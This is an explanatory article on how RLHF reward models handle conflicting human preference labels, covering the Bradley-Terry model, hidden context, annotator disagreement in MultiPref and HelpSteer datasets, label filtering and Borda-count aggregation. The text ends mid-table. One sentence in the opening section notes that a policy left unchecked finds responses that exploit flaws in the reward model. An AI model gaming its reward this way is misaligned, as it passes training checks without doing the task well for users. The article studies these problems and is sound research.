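# Reward models trained on conflicting human preferences, and the cost of labelling each objective separately

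## How a reward model is trained, and where conflicting labels come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule or check with a program, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages in a model's later training, alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

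RLHF depends on a reward model, which scores responses and is trained to predict which ones people prefer. People often want different things from the same prompt, and the training data seldom record what each person wanted, so the reward model has to fit examples that contradict one another. Developers can collect separate labels for every quality they care about, but each added quality raises the cost. Whether this is worth the cost depends on what kind of contradiction the data contain.

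### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. For each of many prompts, the developer samples two or more responses and shows them to annotators, who pick the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Comparing responses is much easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that for something like tone or safety there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Most people can still say which of two answers they like more. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and had annotators rank four to nine responses to each. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

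Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. The remaining layers turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of that list, which is the reward.

Preference labels contain only winners and losers, so the developer needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(A) for the reward of response A and r(B) for the reward of response B to the same prompt. Then

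P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

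If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. At a gap of 3 points, these losses are 0.05 and 3.05, so the loss is large when a label contradicts a confident score. When labels on a pair conflict, an intermediate gap gives the lowest total loss. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, that gap is 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that an annotator chooses A.

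Both formulas depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the developer could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss, as *PerSPL* (2026) shows. A reward therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. A losing answer to one question can have a reward of 100 while a winning answer to another has a reward of 1, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly.

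The last step trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

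maximise: average reward − β × (distance of the policy from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that fits the policy to the preference labels without a separate reward model. Conflicting labels are still a problem for it because it uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

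### One reward function, and noise around it

The formula treats disagreement between annotators as error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally states the assumption that there is a single reward function such that, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the probability of each choice is the logistic function of the reward gap. This probability does not depend on who the annotator is. The formula therefore assumes that everyone ranks the responses in the same order, and that a label against that order is a mistake, which is more likely when the two responses are close in quality.

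If most labels favour response A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of three scores can reproduce all three preferences. Such cycles do occur, typically when labellers focus on a different attribute in each comparison.

The more common failure is harder to detect because the labels still fit the formula. If 73% of the labels on a pair favour A, the formula fits them with a gap of about 1. Those labels could come from 100 annotators who would each choose A about three times in four, or from 73 who always choose A and 27 who always choose B. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, but in the second it doesn't match any annotator's preference.

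A common refinement gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the reward gap, so that careful annotators usually choose the response with the higher reward and careless ones choose almost at random. This helps account for carelessness but still assumes a single reward function, so an annotator who consistently wants the opposite of the majority would be treated as a very poor judge of what the majority prefers.

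### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. It writes the value of a response as u(a, z), where a is what the model sees (the prompt and response) and z is the hidden context. The reward model has to predict choices from a alone, so it fits an average over the values of z in the data.

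Their motivating example is a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, while the other 20% badly need the information. If each customer chooses accordingly, one label in five favours the response about the grant, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts its reward 1.39 below the alternative. The policy then learns to leave the grant out, for poor students as well as rich ones. Nobody made a mistake in labelling. The intensity of the minority's need also vanished, because a comparison records which response won and never by how much it mattered. (With many responses in play, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, the averaging follows a known voting rule, the Borda count.)

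In that example, the hidden context is who the annotator was. Annotators also differ in simple matters of taste. When a model explains a technical concept, some people want a short definition, while others want a long explanation with examples, formal notation, or an analogy. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) treats these as legitimate differences in what helps a given person, with no answer objectively better.

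Context can also be hidden when a developer merges labels collected under different instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is the standard example. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for one half of it and the more harmless response for the other half. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, and one response complies while the other refuses, the compliant response can win under the helpfulness instruction and lose under the harmlessness instruction. A reward model trained on both halves does not receive the instruction as input.

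Labels can also conflict because of facts that only the annotator knows. An engineer whose production system is down and a student in the first week of a programming course may use the same words to ask for an explanation of an error message, but prefer different answers. Even one person's choice can depend on whether they are in a hurry. This kind of conflict would disappear if the prompt included the missing fact. What counts as hidden context therefore depends on what the developer chose to give the model.

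Finally, people are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to believe those ratings reflect a stable preference. Pairwise choices also vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated identical comparisons three days later preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this inconsistency as hidden context too, with z representing the passing state of mind that influenced the choice. This is the source of conflicting labels that the Bradley-Terry model was built to handle, at least when the errors are independent of the responses' content.

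### People who differ and objectives that differ

People often confuse two of these sources, conflict between annotators and conflict between objectives. Annotators conflict when they answer the same question but want different things. An objective is a single named quality, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. When a response is better on one objective and worse on another, a single annotator whose views haven't changed will give opposite labels depending on which objective they are told to judge.

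In pooled labels, merged from many annotators without a record of who gave them, the two look the same. Imagine a prompt with a short answer A and a long answer B, and 1,000 labels of which 600 favour A. At least three different histories could lie behind that split:

| What produced the 600–400 split | What the same annotator does when asked again |
|---|---|
| 600 annotators like short answers and 400 like long ones | Makes the same choice |
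| All annotators agree, but 600 labels answer "which is quicker to read?" and 400 answer "which is more complete?" | Makes the same choice under the same question, and the opposite choice under the other |
| All annotators lean slightly towards A and choose with some randomness | Makes the same choice about 52% of the time |

The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in every row. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. To tell the rows apart, a developer needs data that the pool lacks, such as annotator identities, the wording of each instruction, or repeated questions.

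Even a record of the instructions can mislead, because annotators may interpret the same word differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each answers consistently, so asking again doesn't expose the problem, and the data look like a clash of personal values even though the annotators were judging different things. A better questionnaire would fix this. If the annotators would still disagree once the question was clear, personalisation may be the right response. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement that comes from inattention or vague guidelines, which developers should fix, from disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience, which they should keep and study.

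Research on the problem also blurs the distinction, sometimes for convenience. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) present a theory of annotator "subpopulations", each with its own reward function. But they built two of their training sets from responses already rated on several attributes. They turned each attribute's ratings into separate preference labels, dropped the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest, so the conflict in those sets is between attributes. Separating the labels in these sets shows that a method can recover objectives from mixed labels, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the method would recover groups of real people.

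Conflicts between objectives and conflicts between people are connected. In a simple model, each person gives each objective a weight. Suppose a short answer scores 2 points higher than a long one on brevity and 2 points lower on completeness. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on brevity and 30% on completeness prefers the short answer by 0.8 points, and someone with the opposite weights prefers the long answer by 0.8. Labelling each objective separately would measure the two 2-point gaps but not anyone's weights. Some differences between people may not be explained by weights on any list of qualities a developer chose in advance.

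### Three courses open to a builder

The cheapest option, and the usual one, is to pool the labels and train one reward model. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes a literature in which researchers assume people's preferences are alike and settle disagreements by majority vote or a similar rule. Pooling needs no new data and gives each response one score for everybody. It is sound where the disagreement is mostly noise.

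A builder can instead have annotators judge every response or pair separately for helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and so on, then train a reward model, or one output of a shared model, for each objective. Annotators then no longer have to combine several criteria into one judgement. Shen and colleagues object that such labels are expensive, that existing datasets cover only a few preset attributes, and that many of these datasets rely on another language model for the labelling. Someone must also decide how to combine the scores.

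The remaining option is to model each person separately. A personalised reward model computes a score r(x, y, u) from the prompt x, the response y and the user u. It can learn from ordinary comparisons as long as the data show which ones came from the same person. Gârbacea argues that personalised models should replace aggregation entirely, within safety limits common to all users. Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether annotators have stable preferences, and the "Hello" ratings suggest that for some prompts they don't. Liu and colleagues would first decide whether to estimate an average person's reward, a subgroup's or each individual's; pooling the labels also settles this, usually without anyone having considered it.

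## Inspecting a preference dataset for disagreement

To find out whether the disagreement in a dataset is mostly noise, a builder has to look at the unmerged labels. The builder first needs a table with one row per judgement, giving the prompt, the two responses, the choice and an annotator ID.

A preference dataset often contains no record of disagreement because only one annotator judged each pair, which Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond the Binary* as the usual practice. They drew 25 pairs at random from each of six datasets, including HH-RLHF, and asked three annotators to classify them. By majority, the annotators judged that 106 of the 150 prompts allowed several correct answers, so people could have disagreed about many pairs in ways the original labels could not show. Padmakumar and colleagues considered relabelling the data too expensive, so they had a language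 model simulate ten judgements per pair. These simulated judgements only predict how people would split.

Other developers collect several labels per pair but publish only the merged result. The individual annotations for MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, two widely used datasets, were unpublished until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released them with the creators' help in *Diverging Preferences*. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models, not people. It is reasonable to treat such votes as synthetic annotators, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does, but they don't show how often humans disagree.

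### How often annotators choose different winners

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed study of the question so far, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, and they could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA left out of its public release because the annotators disagreed too much. Three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two scores. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

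Zhang and colleagues count a pair as "diverging" if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. The second condition sensibly removes many coin-toss cases, because it excludes pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. If a significant preference is required on each side, the shares fall to 11% and 15%.

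The 39% and the 24% don't show that MultiPref's annotators are more divided, because the stricter count reverses the order of the two datasets and their collection methods differ. Subtracting scores produces ties that a direct comparison would break. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's annotators also compared the HelpSteer2 responses directly, in the same task as the ratings, and consistently favoured one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Having more annotators per pair also makes a split more likely. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, three annotators will produce at least one vote for each side 63% of the time, four annotators 75% and five annotators 83%.

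Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low, but kappa can't show whether the annotators were careless or wanted different things.

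### Ten causes, and how far to trust them

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
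| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output, mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response spent 356 words on the factors to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another cause is underspecification, as in the HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. The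 user could have wanted either. Refusals also cause disagreement, as when one response declined a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other complied enthusiastically.

The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts, so these percentages are unlikely to carry over to a new dataset. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content, which probably explains the zeros in the HelpSteer2 column.

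Three of the researchers tested the scheme by independently coding 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa for choosing an identical set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are usable, but careful readers still disagree fairly often about why annotators disagreed.

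The study's best-known claim is that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreements reflect "individual predilections" and not annotator errors. They do not explain how they arrived at 75%. It can't come from adding up the table's rows, because one pair can have several causes and the columns sum to 161% and 162%.

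Subtraction gives a rough check of the "over 75%" claim. If every diverging pair has at least one of the ten causes, then at least 86% of the MultiPref pairs and 76% of the HelpSteer2 pairs have a cause other than error. Excluding disputes about refusals as well lowers the minimum for style and underspecification together to 41% and 68%, though the true shares could be much higher where causes overlap. The frequencies therefore support "over 75%" if refusals count as individual leanings, which seems fair. They do not establish the narrower claim about style and vague prompts.

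The samples are also small. With 100 coded pairs, a 24% share for errors has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 33%, and with 50 pairs the interval widens to 14% to 37%. The error category also includes more than annotator carelessness, because two people may both notice a mistake in a response but disagree about how much it matters.

A harder problem is that the coders inferred the causes from the text. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a coder can easily attribute a disagreement to length when it had another cause. The same annotators also never repeated their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison after three days stuck with 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, so some of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would probably disappear if the annotators compared the responses again. The taxonomy does establish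 that most disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about. This doesn't show that these annotators hold lasting, different preferences, but it is enough to reject the assumption that disagreement is only error.

Annotators' own reasons would be better evidence than a coder's guess, and newer datasets increasingly include them. HelpSteer3 includes a short written reason with each annotator's preference. OpenAI built its experimental CoVal dataset to find out which values drive disagreement. For each prompt, participants wrote rubrics describing what they wanted a model to do and avoid.

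Other measurements suggest that disagreement is concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) splits a human-verified dataset into non-controversial and potentially controversial labels. New labels from a language model with human curation matched the originals 87% of the time on the non-controversial part and 77% on the rest. The paper attributes the difficulty partly to tone and to differing expectations about informativeness and safety, and it calls some preferences "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

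### What merging and filtering remove

A majority vote discards the margin, so a pair that split 3–2 gets the same label as a pair that split 5–0. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels, and the models had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

Many developers also delete dissenting labels before they merge the rest. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA collected up to five labels on a pair and kept the three that agreed most. If five annotators chose by flipping a coin, at least three would always pick the same response, so keeping those three would leave labels that agree perfectly on every pair.

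The same rule also has a large effect on labels from real annotators. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to discourage neutral answers. Weighted kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. The team then kept the three closest labels on each task and dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the 22% of remaining tasks whose average label rounded to zero, and kappa rose to 0.878.

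Filtering removed every task on which the retained annotators preferred different responses. If the labels are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so filtering removes the task. If the labels are −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero, so filtering removes the task even though two of the three annotators preferred the first response. Because the scale has no zero, labels that fall on both sides and span at most two points can only be −1s and 1s, and any mixture of three averages a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero. In the 7,118 pairs that remain, the retained annotators therefore always chose the same winner, and kappa is below 1 only because they differed in how strongly they preferred it.

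The filter can also keep a task but remove the labels that show disagreement. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The filter keeps only the last three labels, so the training set shows a clear preference for the second response and omits the two labels favouring the first.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement on its original helpfulness ratings rose similarly, from 0.465 at first collection to 0.706 and then 0.791. Some of this was real improvement, since the team clarified its guidelines along the way. But in the same stage its vendor removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others, which would remove people with consistent but unusual preferences as well as careless ones. About half of all annotations were left out of the final dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in ratings can come from "inherent subjectivity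 or individual preferences", which is partly why they chose a tolerant two-point limit.

NVIDIA publishes individual preferences from up to three annotators for each of HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples, but these understate disagreement. Three to five people labelled each sample, and the published labels are the three that agreed most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. They also excluded samples on which the three closest labels still spanned more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. A study of disagreement would need to keep the subjective samples and remove the annotator errors.

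An audit of HelpSteer3 shows how filtering a preference dataset can hide disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether strong preferences from some annotators predict which response another annotator chose, using that annotator's withheld label. Where the preferences were strongest, the withheld label agreed in all 2,065 cases. The dataset's filter guarantees this result because it excludes samples whose labels span four points or more. If two annotators give a 3 and a 2, a third who prefers the other response must give −1 or lower, which excludes the sample. The withheld label could differ in direction only where the other annotators had slight preferences, and agreement there was still about 96%. The audit rightly warns against reading its 100% figures as universal agreement.

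The practice goes well beyond NVIDIA. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, then reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 as substantial agreement. Clear tasks and better guidelines can also raise agreement, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, goes too far when it argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. Still, a score calculated after filtering mostly reflects the filtering, and a builder should ask for the score calculated before it.

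Filtering out disagreement is defensible if the aim is a single reward model and the questions have right answers, but benchmarks may make it look better than it is. RewardBench, which NVIDIA used to evaluate models trained on HelpSteer2, marks one response in each pair as the winner, so ignoring people who would have chosen the other response doesn't lower a model's score.

### Disagreement over a forced choice

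Even a complete set of labels depends on the question annotators were asked. An annotator who finds both responses good still has to pick one or, at best, call a tie. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when the task is underspecified, this forced choice captures less information than asking annotators to mark every option they consider reasonable.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had twenty participants in Malaysia, from several ethnic groups, judge AI responses to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and labour. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best one. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. Choosing a single winner would discard the other acceptable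 responses. On a question about using Bahasa Melayu in a private company, for example, all three raters accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate norms, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business practice.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, so the 79% figure is less striking than it looks. It mostly shows that people accept responses readily, and it is weak evidence that particular answers reflect particular cultural viewpoints. The written justifications are better evidence of that, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations.

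Their data show how a merging rule can create a false favourite. With only one winner allowed per prompt, the response in position A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. Yet majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so much of A's apparent lead may come from how the ties were broken.

An annotator who accepts two responses may still prefer one of them. Chua and colleagues did not ask for preferences, so their study can't show how often annotators would have chosen different winners. But it suggests that some of the conflict in forced-choice data is between people who would have been content with either response. A reward model that picks the "wrong" response in such a pair does them little harm.

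### What to compute on a new dataset

- Count the labels per pair, both as collected and as released. If the developer collected five and released three, find out how they chose the three. Where the labels on a pair never span more than a fixed number of points, someone has probably filtered them.
- Calculate how often two randomly chosen annotators of the same pair pick different winners. Unlike the share of pairs with any disagreement, this rate does not rise just because a dataset has more labels per pair.
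- Report separately the pairs with a strong preference on each side. They are the best candidates for a real conflict, while slight preferences in opposite directions may mean that nobody cared much.
- Give raw agreement and kappa together. In a check of *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on user preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements on one question, but kappa was −0.010. Nearly all their answers fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.
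- Recalculate agreement after each cleaning step, and record how many labels, pairs and annotators the step removed.
- Compare each annotator with the others who judged the same pairs. Before removing someone who often dissents, check whether the dissent has a pattern, such as always choosing the shorter response.
- Have at least two people read 100 or so disputed pairs and code the causes, using the annotators' written reasons where they exist. Allow several causes per pair, and publish the intervals with the percentages.
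- On a small subset, ask whether each response is acceptable as well as which is better.

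## What a single reward model learns from pooled labels

One pair of responses is enough to show what a reward model learns from annotators who want different things, and what it can't learn no matter how many labels the developer buys.

### Two groups, one score

Imagine a prompt with a detailed answer and a short one. In a group that makes up 60% of the annotators, each person chooses the detailed answer with probability 0.9. In the other 40%, each person chooses it with probability 0.1. The chance that a randomly picked annotator chooses the detailed answer is

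0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Bradley-Terry training on these labels gives the detailed answer a reward that is log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32 higher than the short answer's. Separate reward models for the two groups would give differences of 2.20 and −2.20, so the pooled difference fits neither group.

The model predicts the labels most accurately by always choosing the detailed answer, which matches 58% of them (90% from the larger group and 10% from the smaller). A model that also received each annotator's group as input would be right 90% of the time for both groups. Neither more labels nor a larger network can close this 32-point gap, because the prompt and the two answers are the same whichever group the annotator belongs to.

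A gap of 0.32 means the reward model only slightly favours the detailed answer, but training the policy can turn that into a near-certain choice. With the usual drift penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β). If the starting model writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy writes the detailed answer 96% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when the policy optimises against it.

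Taking a majority vote first widens the gap. Suppose the dataset has many pairs like this one, each labelled by five randomly drawn annotators. The detailed answer wins the vote on 65% of the pairs, and the learned gap rises from 0.32 to 0.61. The gap grows without limit as the number of annotators per pair increases, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### When no set of rewards fits

With only two responses, a Bradley-Terry model can at least reproduce the pooled rate of 58%. With three it may not manage even that. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Each half fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but the pool doesn't:

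| Comparison | First half | Indifferent half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| b over c | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| a over c | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

In a Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are differences between rewards, so they must add up. If a is 0.80 above b and b is 0.80 above c, then a must be 1.60 above c. The pooled figure is 1.05, because the indifferent half keeps the pooled rate below 75% however good a is. The best compromise puts a 0.63 above b and b 0.63 above c, which makes a 1.26 above c. It predicts a rate of 65% for each of the two smaller gaps, compared with 69% in the labels, and 78% for a over c, compared with 74%.

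A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't show that anyone chose irrationally. The misfit is also small, and the compromise ranks the responses correctly. The model's predictions also match the labels on response a's average win rate, which is 71.6%.

### Why the ranking is a Borda count

The slope of the training loss with respect to one response's reward is the model's predicted win rate for that response minus its actual win rate, averaged over opponents. At the minimum, the slope is zero for every response, so its average predicted and actual win rates are equal. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the model ranks responses by how often they actually win on average.

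In voting theory this average is the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training follows it whatever the hidden context is:

r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

where Borda(a) is the probability that a random annotator prefers a to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back through Bradley and Terry to earlier work by Zermelo.

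The theorem requires pairs drawn uniformly from the set of candidate responses, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes the effect of pooling without other sources of error.

A reward model trained on pooled labels can fail to rank first the response that most annotators prefer, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response X has a value of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Response Y has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest. Response Z has a value of 2 for everyone. X has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer Y to Z, so Y wins 65% of its comparisons while X wins 60%, and the pooled model ranks Y first. It gives Y a reward about 0.15 higher than X's,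 and so predicts that 54% of people would choose Y over X, when 60% actually choose X.

Y comes first only because Z is in the set. The ranking of X and Y depends on how often each response appears as an opponent, and if Z made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, X would come first. A developer could cause this by accident. If the sampling model wrote X in three slightly different wordings, Z would be one response in five and X would come first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases reflects the sampling process at least as much as anyone's preferences.

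Majority voting changes how responses are ranked as well as the size of the gaps between them. If the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, the reward model ranks responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which is the Copeland rule. X wins both of its comparisons and comes first. So a step that looks like data cleaning can change which response the policy learns to write.

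If every annotator prefers one response to another, the first must have the higher Borda count, but a reward model that is not free to give each response any score can still rank it lower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training can make this mistake when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and the two responses have almost identical features. Freezing the language model and training only the new last layer produces a reward model that is a weighted sum of this kind. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss that prevents the mistake. Their loss also follows the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so, which the ordinary loss fails to do with X, Y and Z.

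### What comparisons leave out

Pooled labels can favor a response with a lower average value. In the college-admissions example, 80% of the chatbot's customers come from high-income families. Suppose general advice is worth 1 to a high-income student and 0 to a low-income student, while information about the Pell Grant is worth 0 to a high-income student and 10 to a low-income student. The grant information is worth 2.0 on average and the general advice 0.8, but the grant information loses 80% of the comparisons. The labels would be the same if it were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because they record which response a student prefers but not how strongly.

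Allowing for noisy choices helps the grant information, but not enough for it to win. If every student followed the Bradley-Terry formula with these values, high-income students would choose it 27% of the time and low-income students almost always, raising its pooled share to 41.5%.

A response's Borda count is its percentile in each annotator's ranking of the candidates, averaged over annotators. However much an annotator needs a response, they can't contribute more than the top percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which each response had a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the number was the response's value to everyone. From 0.8 up, the value was twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half. A response numbered 0.9 is then worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count works out to 0.5, the same as for a response worth 0.4 to everyone. In the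 simulation, ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

Aggregating preferences by Borda count isn't always a fault. A method that maximised average value would give great influence to whoever had the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, so a compromise can beat a response with both strong support and strong opposition. A developer may want roughly that for an assistant with one personality and millions of users, though the classic objection is that the Borda count rewards blandness.

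The two rankings do agree when the hidden context is something like inattention. If it adds a random amount to the value of each response, drawn independently from the same distribution, then pooled training ranks the responses by average value, under a mild condition on that distribution. The Pell Grant case breaks the assumption of a shared distribution, because students disagree much more about the value of one response than the other.

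No algorithm that learns only from pooled preference labels can always rank responses by their average value to annotators. Suppose the first of two responses is worth 0 to everyone. If the second is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, its average is 1. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average is −1. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so any deterministic method that learns only from them must give the same ranking in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. To find the average, the developer needs data on how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average if the ratings were true utilities, but one person's 4 out of 5 may not mean the same as another's.

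Annotators can also gain by lying about their preferences under a Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a detailed answer first, a short answer second and a useless one last, while 40% put the short answer first and the detailed one second. With honest labels, the detailed answer wins 80% of its comparisons and the short answer 70%. If the 40% pretend to prefer the useless answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer drops to 60% and the short answer wins. This probably matters little when paid annotators see isolated pairs and have no stake in the product. It is a more realistic worry when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who may well care how the chatbot behaves.

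### How much of the error better training could remove

The 60/40 example has an average loss per label of 0.680 at the best possible fit. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693, so the pooled model has learned almost nothing that helps it predict an individual label. A model that knew the group would have a loss of 0.325. The loss of any single reward model on this pair divides into three parts:

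| Source of loss | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
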